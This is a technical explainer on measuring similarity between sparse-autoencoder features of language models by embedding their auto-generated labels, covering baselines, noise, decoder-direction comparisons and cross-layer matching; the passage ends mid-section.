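# Comparing neural features through embeddings of their natural-language explanations

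## Features, labels and the distance between labels

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. Many of them split a network's internal activity into thousands of small components called features, and have a language model write a short description, or label, for each one. They then want to know which features are alike. One measure of this is label distance. A text-embedding model turns each label into a vector, and the angle between two vectors is an estimate of how far apart the two features are in meaning.

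The estimate is indirect because it compares two short texts, each written by a language model, usually from only a few dozen snippets on which the feature was active.

### What a feature is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, as its test case. In that model, the main pathway between layers carries 2,304 numbers per token. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

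A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite these activation vectors. Its encoder turns the activation vector $a(x)$ for an input $x$ into a longer list $h(x)$, and its decoder rebuilds the original from that list:

$$h(x) = f\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a}(x) = \sum_j h_j(x)\,d_j + b$$

Here $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative values with zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{a}(x)$ towards the original and penalises or caps the number of nonzero entries in $h(x)$. The SAEs that Li and colleagues used expand Gemma's 2,304 numbers into 16,384. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs in which fewer than 60 entries are nonzero at once.

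Each entry of $h$ is one feature, with an activation and a decoder direction. The activation $h_j(x)$ measures how strongly the feature is on for a given token, and it is zero for almost all tokens. The decoder direction $d_j$ is a fixed vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction whenever it is on. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, call this pair a latent and keep the word "feature" for the property of the model that the pair may capture. Paulo and colleagues use "feature" for the learned unit itself.

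Some evidence suggests that the split helps. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a description of each and then used the description to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features. In this result, therefore, being more interpretable means being easier to label.

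### How a feature gets its label

After training, a feature has an index number but no label. People cannot label millions of features by hand, so in 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. Most labelling since then has used the same method. Paulo and colleagues give the fullest account of this method for SAE features.

Researchers first run the model and its SAE over a broad sample of text, here 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active. In a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B, on average 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15% never fired, which leaves nothing to base a label on. For each remaining feature, they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens, put double angle brackets around the words on which the feature was active, and list the strength of each activation after the snippet. The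 labeler, the language model that writes the label (here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct), receives the 40 snippets with an instruction to describe concisely what the marked words have in common, and returns one description. For a feature that fired on "return", "retreat" and "circle back", the label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They then score the label by how well it predicts where the feature fires.

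Labels of this kind are cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the cost with Llama at 200 dollars per million features. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, reported that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 cost 1,300 dollars, against roughly 200,000 dollars with earlier methods. The two Llama figures differ about fourfold per feature, presumably because the set-ups differ, but a small team could afford either.

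The labeling method has changed little. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as the labeler and again showed it 32-token windows, now centred on the most active token, with activations rounded to a scale from 0 to 10. Labels are typically 10 or 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

The evidence given to the labeler does vary, which matters a good deal for any measure built on the labels. Paulo and colleagues found that snippets drawn only from a feature's strongest activations yield concise, specific labels that miss much of what the feature responds to. Snippets drawn evenly from the full range of activation strengths can produce labels that are too broad to mean much. Two features could therefore look closer together simply because their snippets came from a wider range of activation strengths.

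Some features are also easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. A labeller that is given only this text will struggle to explain the feature. Neuronpedia, a widely used open platform for browsing features, addresses this with a method called *np_max-act-logits*, which gives the labeller the ten output tokens the feature promotes most as well as the 24 tokens around its strongest activation. In an example from *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), the platform's older method described a feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new method labelled it "cities".

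Lin also wanted to remove padding from labels. If the top word in every snippet is "story", older methods tended to produce labels like "tokens related to the word 'story'". He objected that padding slows the reader down and takes up screen space. It is a bigger problem for label distance, because two labels that both open with "tokens related to" share wording regardless of what their features do.

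The 2026 forum post *not all features are created equal* shows how much the choice of evidence can change a label. One feature fires on the slash in "coffee/tea" and on no other slash. Neuronpedia's method labelled it "or". The post's method used the same language model as labeler, but gave it a short window of surrounding text as evidence, and produced "coffee or tea". An embedder would place those two labels rather far apart. This example was chosen to show off the new method, but the post also includes a failure, in which the method labelled a feature for "big O" notation in computer science as exclamations of surprise or uncertainty.

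It is harder to tell from such cases how common bad labels are. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes invented and over-general explanations as widespread in existing methods, but it introduces a rival method and may overstate the problem.

### From two labels to one number

A text embedder is a neural network that turns text into a vector with a fixed number of entries. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The simplest way to compare two vectors is the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that the two correlate strongly in practice, but the cosine has the advantage of a fixed scale.

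Write $t_j$ for the label of feature $j$ and $E$ for the embedder. The computation has three steps:

$$e_j = E(t_j), \qquad u_j = \frac{e_j}{\lVert e_j \rVert}, \qquad s_{\text{label}}(j,k) = u_j \cdot u_k$$

The last quantity is the label similarity, and label distance is one minus it:

$$d_{\text{label}}(j,k) = 1 - s_{\text{label}}(j,k)$$

Similarity runs from −1 to 1, so label distance runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones. Because the vectors $u_j$ have length one, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is twice the label distance, so both measures rank pairs of features in the same order.

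Take three invented labels and, in place of an embedder's thousands of numbers, three numbers each:

| Feature | Label | Embedding | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | references to dogs | (4, 3, 0) | 5 |
| B | mentions of pets and their owners | (12, 3, 4) | 13 |
| C | closing brackets in Python code | (0, 3, 4) | 5 |

For A and B, the dot product is 4×12 + 3×3 + 0×4 = 57. Dividing by 5×13 gives a similarity of 0.88 and a distance of 0.12. For A and C, the dot product is 9, the similarity is 9/25 = 0.36, and the distance is 0.64. For B and C, the dot product is 25, the similarity is 0.38, and the distance is 0.62. The dog and pet features are therefore close together, and the code feature is far from both, as we would hope.

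The example also shows why the normalisation is needed. The raw dot product of B and C is 25, the same as the dot product of A with itself. Without normalisation, the labels for pets and brackets would look as close as two identical labels for dogs, just because B's vector is long.

Dogs and brackets are unrelated, yet their labels have a similarity of 0.36. All of it comes from the middle number, which is 3 for every label and could represent what the labels have in common as texts, namely that they are short English phrases about what appears in a document. The unrelated-pair baseline is the average similarity between features that have no connection. A score of 0.4 is weak evidence that two features are related if the baseline is 0.36, but much stronger evidence if it is 0.05. The formula doesn't give the baseline, so anyone using the score has to measure it for their particular labels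 and embedder.

### Rival measures, and the appeal of this one

Three other measures use the network itself instead of the labels. Suvorikova and colleagues formally define all three, and also mention agreement between explanations but leave it out of scope.

Decoder similarity is the cosine between two features' decoder directions, and it can be computed from the SAE's weights without running the model. A high value means that the features write in similar directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that decoder similarity does not measure whether the features are active on the same tokens or whether one affects the other. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), however, treats it as a direct measure of whether two features are redundant in meaning.

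Co-activation measures how much two features are active together. It averages the product of their activations over many inputs and rescales the result, so that 0 means they never fire on the same token and 1 means their activations are always in proportion. Computing it requires running text through the model, which is partly why *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) preferred decoder similarity.

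One can also remove each feature's contribution separately and measure how similar the resulting changes in the model's output are across many inputs. These measures can give conflicting results, so there is no single internal standard for label distance to match.

An advantage of label distance over these alternatives is its low cost. The labels often exist already. Embedding services charge about 0.13 dollars per million tokens by Paulo and colleagues' figures, so embedding a million labels of 10 to 20 tokens each would cost between 1.30 and 2.60 dollars. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, but once the labels are embedded, computing the cosines requires no further model calls.

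People can also check the distance between two labels by reading them. If two features are 0.1 apart, anyone can judge from their labels whether that closeness makes sense, which they couldn't do by looking at the features' decoder directions.

The strongest attraction of comparing labels is probably that it works for any pair of labelled features. Suvorikova and colleagues compare decoder directions only between SAEs trained at the same place in the same model, since otherwise the directions need not lie in the same space. Other researchers match decoder directions across layers, but they have to assume that the layers share coordinates, and the cosine is undefined between models whose activation vectors have different dimensions. Co-activation doesn't require shared coordinates, but it does require running both networks on the same text and aligning their tokens. Labels are all in English,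 so the same formula can compare a feature from an early layer of Gemma with one from a late layer of Llama, or two neighbours in one SAE. The results may not deserve equal trust in both cases, especially if different labelers wrote the two labels from different kinds of evidence.

### What people use it for

The most common use of label embeddings is search. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors by the similarity between their query and the text of the labels. This search compares a query with a label, whereas label distance compares two labels, but both use the same arithmetic and can go wrong in most of the same ways.

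ConceptViz, built by Li and colleagues, lets users search for features by concept and view them on a map. Its labels come from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the text that most activates each feature. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns the user's query and every label into vectors of 3,072 numbers. The system ranks all features by the cosine similarity between their labels and the query, then recommends the layers whose SAEs supply the most features to the top 10, top 100 and top 1,000. To draw the map, it uses UMAP, which reduces the vectors to two dimensions using cosine distance and is designed to keep neighbours close together. The system also groups the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters and tags each with its most characteristic words.

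The vectors on the map are embeddings of the labels, although Li and colleagues call them "feature embeddings", which could suggest that they come from inside the SAE. Each vector has 3,072 entries, the embedder's output size, whereas Gemma's activations have 2,304 and the SAE's feature list has 16,384. The vectors are also called explanation vectors in the description of the interface. Points close together on the map represent features with similar labels, and the map contains no other information about how the features behave.

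Their two worked cases show both the map's uses and its limits. In one, a user searching for "plant" found a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". A snippet that used "plant" to mean a factory activated it strongly, even though the embedder judged the snippet far from the label. The feature was responding to the word more than to its botanical meaning, which the label did not mention. In the other, a user looked up features that fire on names like Superman and Batman. Three of them were in clusters tagged technical, medical and scientific, and the one the user opened did fire on a mix of unrelated text. Two features near each other on the map, one labelled as superhero characters and one concerned with heroic films, were both relevant. Yet the film feature responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, a difference the user found only by entering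 names. The system's designers chose both cases, so the cases provide little evidence of how often the map misleads.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use labels to analyse collections of documents. Their toolkit runs each document through Llama 3.3 70B and records how strongly each SAE feature fires anywhere in it. Of the SAE's 65,536 features, 61,521 came with labels. To study one aspect of the documents, a user can keep only the features whose labels resemble a key phrase. For 1,000 worked answers to school mathematics problems, the researchers kept the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" and grouped the answers by those features alone. The resulting groups reflected the style of reasoning; one style, for example, was built on "First" and "Then". Ordinary text embeddings had grouped the same answers by subject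 (time and speed, money, counting objects).

The boundaries between the style groups were somewhat unclear. A language model given only the group descriptions correctly assigned between 55% and 75% of the answers in each style group, compared with more than 90% in two of the three subject groups. Filtering by label found the aspect that the user had asked for, and a synthetic test on 960 news paragraphs gave a similar result. The exact ranking of the 500 labels hardly matters in this use, because a few dozen badly labelled features among them would add noise without changing what the groups are about.

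The toolkit also compares labels directly with each other, and a single error matters more in these comparisons. To find surprising correlations in a dataset, Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of features that appear in the same documents far more often than expected by chance. Most such pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet", so they discard pairs with similar labels. In one set of tests, they kept only pairs with a label similarity below 0.2. A wrong label can let an uninteresting pair through this filter or remove an interesting one. The cut-off also assumes that the embedder in use scores unrelated labels below 0.2. In the toy example above, the labels for dogs and closing brackets scored at least 0.2, so the filter would have discarded this unrelated pair.

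## Theory: what label distance can recover

We need a standard for how alike two features really are before we can say that a filter on label similarity let the wrong pair through. Several standards are possible, and they can conflict completely.

### Three internal yardsticks

With decoder directions scaled to length one, the three internal measures that Suvorikova and colleagues define have these formulas:

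$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k$$

$$s_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j\,h_k\big] \,/\, (r_j\,r_k)$$

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_j \cdot c_k\big] \,/\, (q_j\,q_k)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs, and $c_j(x)$ is the change in the model's output when we remove feature $j$'s contribution on input $x$. The divisors $r_j$ and $q_j$ are the root-mean-square sizes of the activation $h_j$ and the output change $c_j$ over the same inputs. Decoder similarity is thus the cosine between two features' decoder directions, co-activation is the cosine between their activations across inputs, and causal similarity is the cosine between their output changes across inputs.

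Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two constructions that decoder similarity and co-activation put no limits on each other. In one, the model's activation vector always points in direction $u$ and only its length $z$ varies. One feature, say for mild annoyance, fires when $z$ is at most 2, and another, say for rage, fires when $z$ is above 2. Both write in direction $u$, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their co-activation is 0.

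In the other construction, the activation vector is $z(u_1 + u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are at right angles. Both features fire with strength $z$ on every input, but one writes $u_1$ and the other writes $u_2$, so co-activation is now 1 and decoder similarity is 0. The SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly in both constructions, so bad training can't explain the disagreement between the two measures.

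Causal similarity depends on both of the others, though not in a simple way. Suppose that a small change in the activation vector always changes the output through the same matrix $J$. Then, to a first approximation,

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = s_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

The annoyance and rage features therefore have a causal similarity of 0, even though each pushes the output the same way when it is on. Because of the matrix $J$, features with very similar decoder directions can also have opposite effects. If two directions have a cosine of 0.98 but the part they share has no effect on the output, only the small part in which they differ affects it, and removing one feature has the opposite effect to removing the other.

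Two nearly parallel decoder directions needn't represent the same thing to the rest of the model, because a direction's effect depends on the layers that come after it. This is a problem for the view in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that decoder directions are the right place to look for redundancy. The paper argues that a feature's activation measures how much of it is present, while its decoder direction determines what it represents.

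These are worst cases, and results for trained SAEs can be better. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compared features from two SAEs for GPT-2. Among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity explained 87% of the variance in co-activation. This is reassuring for near-duplicates, but most pairs in a large SAE presumably fall well below 0.5.

Other results are less encouraging. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* looked for cases in Pythia-160M, a small open model, where a feature at one layer and a feature in the next layer's update jointly produce a third feature. In 38,125 cases, removing the update feature shifted the third by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of these, neither contributing feature had a decoder similarity of 0.7 or more with the third. The figure for Gemma-3-4B was 53.6%, from a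 test of only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates. This evidence is somewhat indirect, since one feature can cause another without resembling it.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes another way a feature's direction can fail to match its firing. Many SAEs keep only the few strongest features on each token, so a feature can have exactly the right decoder direction and still almost never fire, because another feature is usually kept instead. Across the two SAEs in that audit, how well a feature's direction matched its target correlated at 0.657 with how specific the effect of removing the feature was.

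Suvorikova and colleagues leave agreement between explanations out of scope, so their results don't settle which of the three yardsticks, if any, label distance should match. Most labelers work from the text that activates a feature, but I don't think every mismatch between label distance and co-activation is an error. For example, a feature for "Monday" and a feature for "Tuesday" would never fire on the same token, so their co-activation would be 0. Most people would still call them close in meaning, and their labels would be close too.

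Because there is no single standard for difference in meaning, a high correlation between label distance and one of these measures is evidence only that labels track the property it measures. A low correlation could mean that the labels are bad or that the measure reflects something else.

### Why identical labels do not imply identical features

In the earlier example, two features always fire together but write in orthogonal directions. A labeler that receives only snippets and activation strengths gets the same evidence for both, so any difference between their labels is noise. On average, their label distance is the same as the distance between two labels of a single feature. A better labeler or embedder can't help, since nothing in the prompt distinguishes the features. It might help to add the output tokens that each feature promotes, as Neuronpedia's newer method does.

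Even when the evidence differs, a label of 10 or 20 tokens may be too short to express the difference. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example from TinyStories-1M, a small model trained on children's stories. They trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, then matched the features of one SAE to those of another. To do this, they gave each feature a mass equal to its share of the SAE's total squared activation and distributed that mass among its counterparts, favouring those with high co-activation.

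Two of the features had the same top tokens, "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first feature's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's mass. The rest came from other features in the first SAE. A label such as "family members" would fit both features and hide this asymmetry. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that these fractions don't establish that two features have the same meaning.

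Labels can also coincide because they are too broad. *SAEExplainer* describes a Gemma feature for the Dart programming language, which Neuronpedia had labelled "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all, while one written to fit a label that named Dart and its core library activated it strongly. The paper chose this example to promote its own labelling method, but the broad label would suit many code features, and label distance could not separate features that shared it. *SAEExplainer* uses the term "semantic collision" for two features that have distant decoder directions but very similar label embeddings.

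### A label embedding in four parts

A simple model helps to separate these effects. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has published it as a finding. Suppose that the embedding of a label is the sum of four parts:

$$e = b + g + d + n$$

The part $b$ is the style that all labels share, such as being a short English phrase that begins with "references to". The part $g$ is the general topic, such as programming, and $d$ is the specific content, such as the Dart language. This $d$ is unrelated to the decoder direction $d_j$. The last part, $n$, is label noise, which changes each time the labeler writes a new label for the same feature.

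Let the squared lengths of the four parts be 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20. Assume also that different parts are always at right angles, as are the topics, contents and noise of different labels unless the labels share them. The squared lengths add up to 1, so the whole embedding has length one and the cosine is just a dot product. Parts at right angles contribute nothing to a dot product, which leaves only the parts that two labels share:

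- Two unrelated features share only $b$, so their expected similarity is 0.40.
- Two features of one topic share $b$ and $g$, which gives 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.
- Two labels of the same feature share everything except noise, which gives 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.80.

The usable scale therefore runs from 0.40 to 0.80, the highest similarity we can expect even between two explanations of the same feature. A similarity of 0.65 means only that the two features have the same topic.

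The table lists these values and several variations. In the five-label columns, each side of the comparison is the average of five label embeddings.

| Pair | One label each | Style removed | Vague labels | Five labels each | Five vague labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features | 0.40 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Two features, one topic | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| One feature, labelled twice | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

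**Removing the style.** In the model, the average embedding over many varied labels is $b$, because the other parts cancel. Subtracting it leaves vectors with squared length 0.60. Unrelated features then have a similarity of 0, two features on the same topic have 0.25/0.60 = 0.42, and two labels for the same feature have 0.40/0.60 = 0.67.

Real embedders have a component like $b$. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and found that the mean was far from zero for most embedders and nearly the same across languages. In the five embedders they examined most closely, the mean's length ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. The expected cosine of two independently drawn texts is the square of that length, so the baseline cosine for unrelated Wikipedia sentences would range from about 0.04 to 0.72 across these embedders.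 The baseline is probably higher for labels that all follow one format.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives an extreme hypothetical case for word vectors. If random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, two uses of a word with a similarity of 0.95 are unusually far apart, even though 0.95 seems high. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the random-word average from the score.

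Removing the style makes similarity scores easier to read, but it may not improve the ranking of pairs. In the model, it turns every similarity $s$ into $(s - 0.40)/0.60$, which leaves the order unchanged. On standard text benchmarks, Ren and colleagues found that removing the mean direction raised average scores by at most 0.69 percentage points across the five embedders and lowered one very slightly. A more aggressive correction, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, lowered all five scores, by up to 5.18 points. None of these benchmarks used feature labels, but the results are a reason to subtract the mean without rescaling.

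**Vague labels.** Suppose the labeler names the topic but leaves out the specific content, $d$. The embedding then has a squared length of 0.85. Two labels share 0.65 of this whether they describe the same feature or different features of one topic, so their similarity is 0.65/0.85 = 0.76 in both cases. Subtracting the style doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because both similarities become 0.25/0.45 = 0.56.

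**Averaging several labels.** Labeling each feature several times and averaging the embeddings can reduce label noise. If the noise is independent across labels, averaging $m$ labels cuts the noise's squared length from 0.20 to $0.20/m$ and leaves the other parts of the embedding unchanged. With five labels averaged on each side of the comparison, a feature's similarity to itself rises from 0.80 to 0.80/0.84 = 0.95, while the similarity between two features of one topic rises only to 0.77. The gap between the two similarities grows from 0.15 to 0.18.

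Averaging does not fix vagueness, because if all five labels omit $d$, their average omits it too. Averaging also makes the problem harder to notice. Two different features of one topic, with five vague labels each, have a similarity of 0.94, and this approaches 1 with more labels. Someone who sees such a stable, high score could easily conclude that the features are duplicates.

A labeler bias that affects every label equally is part of $b$, so subtracting the mean removes it. A bias that affects only some features remains, even after averaging over repeated labels. Suppose the labeler tends to describe anything containing brackets as "code syntax", and this accounts for 0.10, half of what we have been calling noise. Two otherwise unrelated features that both contain brackets then have a similarity of 0.50 instead of 0.40. Relabelling shrinks the rest of the noise but not this 0.10. Using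 several different labelers should help more, provided they don't all share the same bias.

### What noise does to a correlation

Noise matters in another way when researchers compare label similarity with some other measure over many pairs of features. Even if the two are closely related, noise in either one makes the observed correlation weaker. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

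$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_x R_y}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

$R$ is the reliability of a measure, the share of its variation that isn't noise. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two variables' standard deviations. As *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* explains in a study of yeast, independent errors cancel out on average in the covariance but still inflate the standard deviations, so the correlation shrinks toward zero.

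If label similarity has a reliability of 0.6, co-activation has a reliability of 0.9, and the true correlation between them is 0.7, we would observe a correlation of 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.51. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only about 0.73. Collecting more pairs doesn't fix this, because this kind of error doesn't cancel as the sample grows (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020, *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*).

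Researchers can estimate the reliability of label similarity by labelling every feature twice, scoring the same pairs with each set of labels, and correlating the two sets of scores. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$ gives an estimate of the true one. This correction is rather unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* describes a simulation, based on realistic values from psychological tests, in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation can't exceed 1. I would treat a corrected correlation as a rough indication of how much noise could be lowering the observed one.

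A more basic limitation is that relabelling measures only whether labels are repeatable. In the four-part model, the same correction applies to the cosine of a single pair. With the style removed, two features of one topic have a similarity of 0.42, and one feature labelled twice has 0.67. Dividing the first by the second, before rounding, gives 0.625, which is exactly the similarity the two features would have without noise. For vague labels, both similarities are 0.56, so removing the noise gives a corrected similarity of 1, even though the two features are different.

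The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. Saccenti and colleagues show that an error common to both can raise the observed correlation. With equal true variances and error sizes in both measures, they get

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}} + \gamma^2}{1 + \xi^2 + \gamma^2}$$

where $\xi^2$ is the independent error variance and $\gamma^2$ the shared error variance, each as a fraction of the true variance. If the true correlation is 0 and both fractions are 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.17. This could easily happen when human raters judge how alike two features are by reading the labels. A wrong label misleads the raters and the embedder in the same way, and the two will agree for a bad reason. Raters who look at the activating snippets avoid this, though they still depend on the same selection of text as the labeler if they see the same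 snippets.

### Where the model breaks down

The assumption of right angles is the least realistic. Topics are similar to different degrees. A feature for Python is closer to one for Java than to one for spreadsheets, and all three are closer to each other than to one for dogs. Specific contents can overlap too. Real similarities will therefore spread out between the model's three values, with no clean cut-off between "same topic" and "same feature".

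The proportions also vary from label to label. A long label that lists examples may contain much more specific content than a two-word label, and different embedders will weigh style and topic differently. If some labels in a collection are vague and others are precise, subtracting the mean can change the ranking of pairs, which it couldn't do in the model. If two labelers wrote the labels, their styles may also differ. Features labelled by the same labeler will then look closer together than features labelled by different labelers, unless we subtract a separate mean for each labeler.

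The model also treats noise as small random variation around fixed content. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* considers a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. One labelling might describe it as Greek philosophy and the next as Californian cities, and the average of the two embeddings might not be close to either topic. The noise is also not fully independent if every labelling uses the same 40 snippets, because an unrepresentative snippet will mislead the labeler each time. Using fresh snippets for each label would turn at least some of that repeated error into noise that averaging can reduce.

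Finally, the model predicts expected similarities but not how much individual pairs vary around them. This matters most in searches for near-duplicates. With millions of pairs to rank, the top of the list will include many whose label noise happened to be similar. If we relabelled those features, we should expect most of the top pairs to have less similar labels.

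## Comparisons with decoder directions

Decoder directions are a convenient check on label distance because they come from the SAE's weights, without a labeler or text embedder. A bad label therefore can't cause a corresponding error in decoder similarity. If two features are close on both measures, that is evidence that they have something in common, but disagreement between the measures is much harder to interpret.

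### Matching features across layers

In the first version of their paper on automatic labelling (October 2024), Paulo and colleagues used label embeddings to compare the layers of Gemma 2 9B, an early large-scale use of the method. They wanted to know how much the SAEs at different layers overlap, because if neighbouring layers have almost the same features, training and labelling an SAE for every layer is a waste of effort.

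Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs of about 16,000 features each, some trained on the residual stream and some on MLP outputs. They had reason to expect overlap between neighbouring layers in the residual stream, the main pathway between layers. The stream carries a running total to which each layer adds an update, so neighbouring layers should hold similar vectors. An MLP's output contains only its own contribution to that update, so the MLP outputs of neighbouring layers needn't have much in common.

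They first had to decide which features to compare. The numbering of features in an SAE is arbitrary, since shuffling the encoder and decoder in the same way leaves the SAE's behaviour unchanged. Feature 500 in one layer therefore has no special connection to feature 500 in the next. Paulo and colleagues paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one assignment between two lists. Write $d_j$ for the decoder directions in one layer and $d'_k$ for those in the other. The algorithm finds the pairing $\pi$ with the largest total:

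$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_j d_j \cdot d'_{\pi(j)}$$

Suppose feature 1 has a decoder similarity of 0.9 with feature A and 0.8 with feature B, while feature 2 has 0.8 with A and 0.1 with B. Pairing the closest features first matches 1 with A and 2 with B, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total, so it matches 1 with B and 2 with A, for a total of 1.6, even though feature 1 is closer to A. The algorithm also gives every feature a partner, even if nothing in the other layer resembles it.

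With the pairs fixed, Paulo and colleagues embedded the labels. They stacked the embeddings of one layer into a matrix $E$, with one row per feature, and those of the other layer into a matrix $E'_\pi$, with its rows in the matched order. They left out any pair in which either feature had no label. Finally, they took the Frobenius inner product of the two matrices, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds everything up:

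$$\langle E, E'_\pi \rangle_F = \sum_j \sum_k E_{jk}\,E'_{\pi(j)k} = \sum_j e_j \cdot e'_{\pi(j)}$$

The inner sum over $k$ is the dot product of two label embeddings. If all the embeddings have length one, each dot product is a label similarity, and the Frobenius inner product is the sum of these similarities over the matched pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the average similarity.

Neighbouring residual-stream layers scored higher for similarity than neighbouring MLP layers. The decoder matrices showed the same pattern after matching. Paulo and colleagues concluded that researchers with limited computing power should train wider SAEs on a subset of residual-stream layers, perhaps every second or third one. They suggested training on MLP outputs for researchers who care more about variety.

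### What the layer scores leave open

The ordering is plausible, but it's hard to tell how much overlap the scores represent because Paulo and colleagues gave no baseline for unrelated pairs of labels. For the decoders, they reported the inner products before and after matching, and the unmatched figure serves as a baseline because the original numbering is arbitrary. Shuffling the rows of one label matrix would have given the same kind of baseline for labels with almost no extra work.

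In the four-part model of a label embedding, unrelated features had an expected similarity of 0.40, and two labels of the same feature had 0.80. An average of 0.60 over the matched pairs could then mean that half the features have an exact counterpart in the next layer and half have none, or that nearly all have a loosely related one. If the true baseline were 0.60, the same average would be no evidence of overlap.

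Paulo and colleagues did not specify which embedder they used for this comparison or whether they scaled its vectors to length one. Without scaling, labels with longer vectors affect the score more. A raw sum also grows with the number of labelled feature pairs, so two layers with fewer unlabelled features would score higher even if their matched labels were no more alike.

The gap between the residual stream and the MLPs may come from less overlap among MLP features, noisier labels, or both. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for MLP features were slightly worse at predicting where the features fire, and noisier labels would lower the score even if the overlap were the same. Less overlap is probably the main cause, because the difference in label quality was small and the decoder result doesn't depend on labels. However, the label scores don't show how much each cause contributed.

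Paulo and colleagues also wanted to check the labelling. They reasoned that if a feature in one layer and "the same" feature in the next receive very different labels, the pipeline must be inconsistent and noisy. This is a sensible rough test, but it conflicts with using the score to measure overlap, because the test assumes that the matched features are the same, while measuring overlap assumes that the labels are good. A low score could mean that either assumption is wrong. A high score is also ambiguous, because labels that are equally vague in both layers will match very well.

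The pairing can also depend on which of a feature's vectors we use. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to match features from a public set of Gemma SAEs to those of a new SAE trained for a specific domain. It matched them once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, the vector that determines when a feature fires. Most features with a close decoder match also had high encoder similarity, but a smaller group were paired with one feature by decoder and a different one by encoder. For such features, a difference between labels might come from the choice of partner rather than a labelling error.

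### Neighbours by decoder and neighbours by label

A matched pair is the best match available under a constraint, so its members aren't always close neighbours. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) compared neighbours directly in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*. They took six features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found each one's ten nearest neighbours by decoder similarity and its ten nearest by label similarity, using BGE-large-en-v1.5 to embed the labels.

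To compare the two sets of neighbours, they used a property called feature nonlocality, which measures how much of the preceding text affects a feature's activation. Take a token on which feature $j$ fires. For each position $t$ up to and including that token, compute how sensitive the activation $h_j$ is to a small change in $x_t$, the vector with which the model first represents the token at that position:

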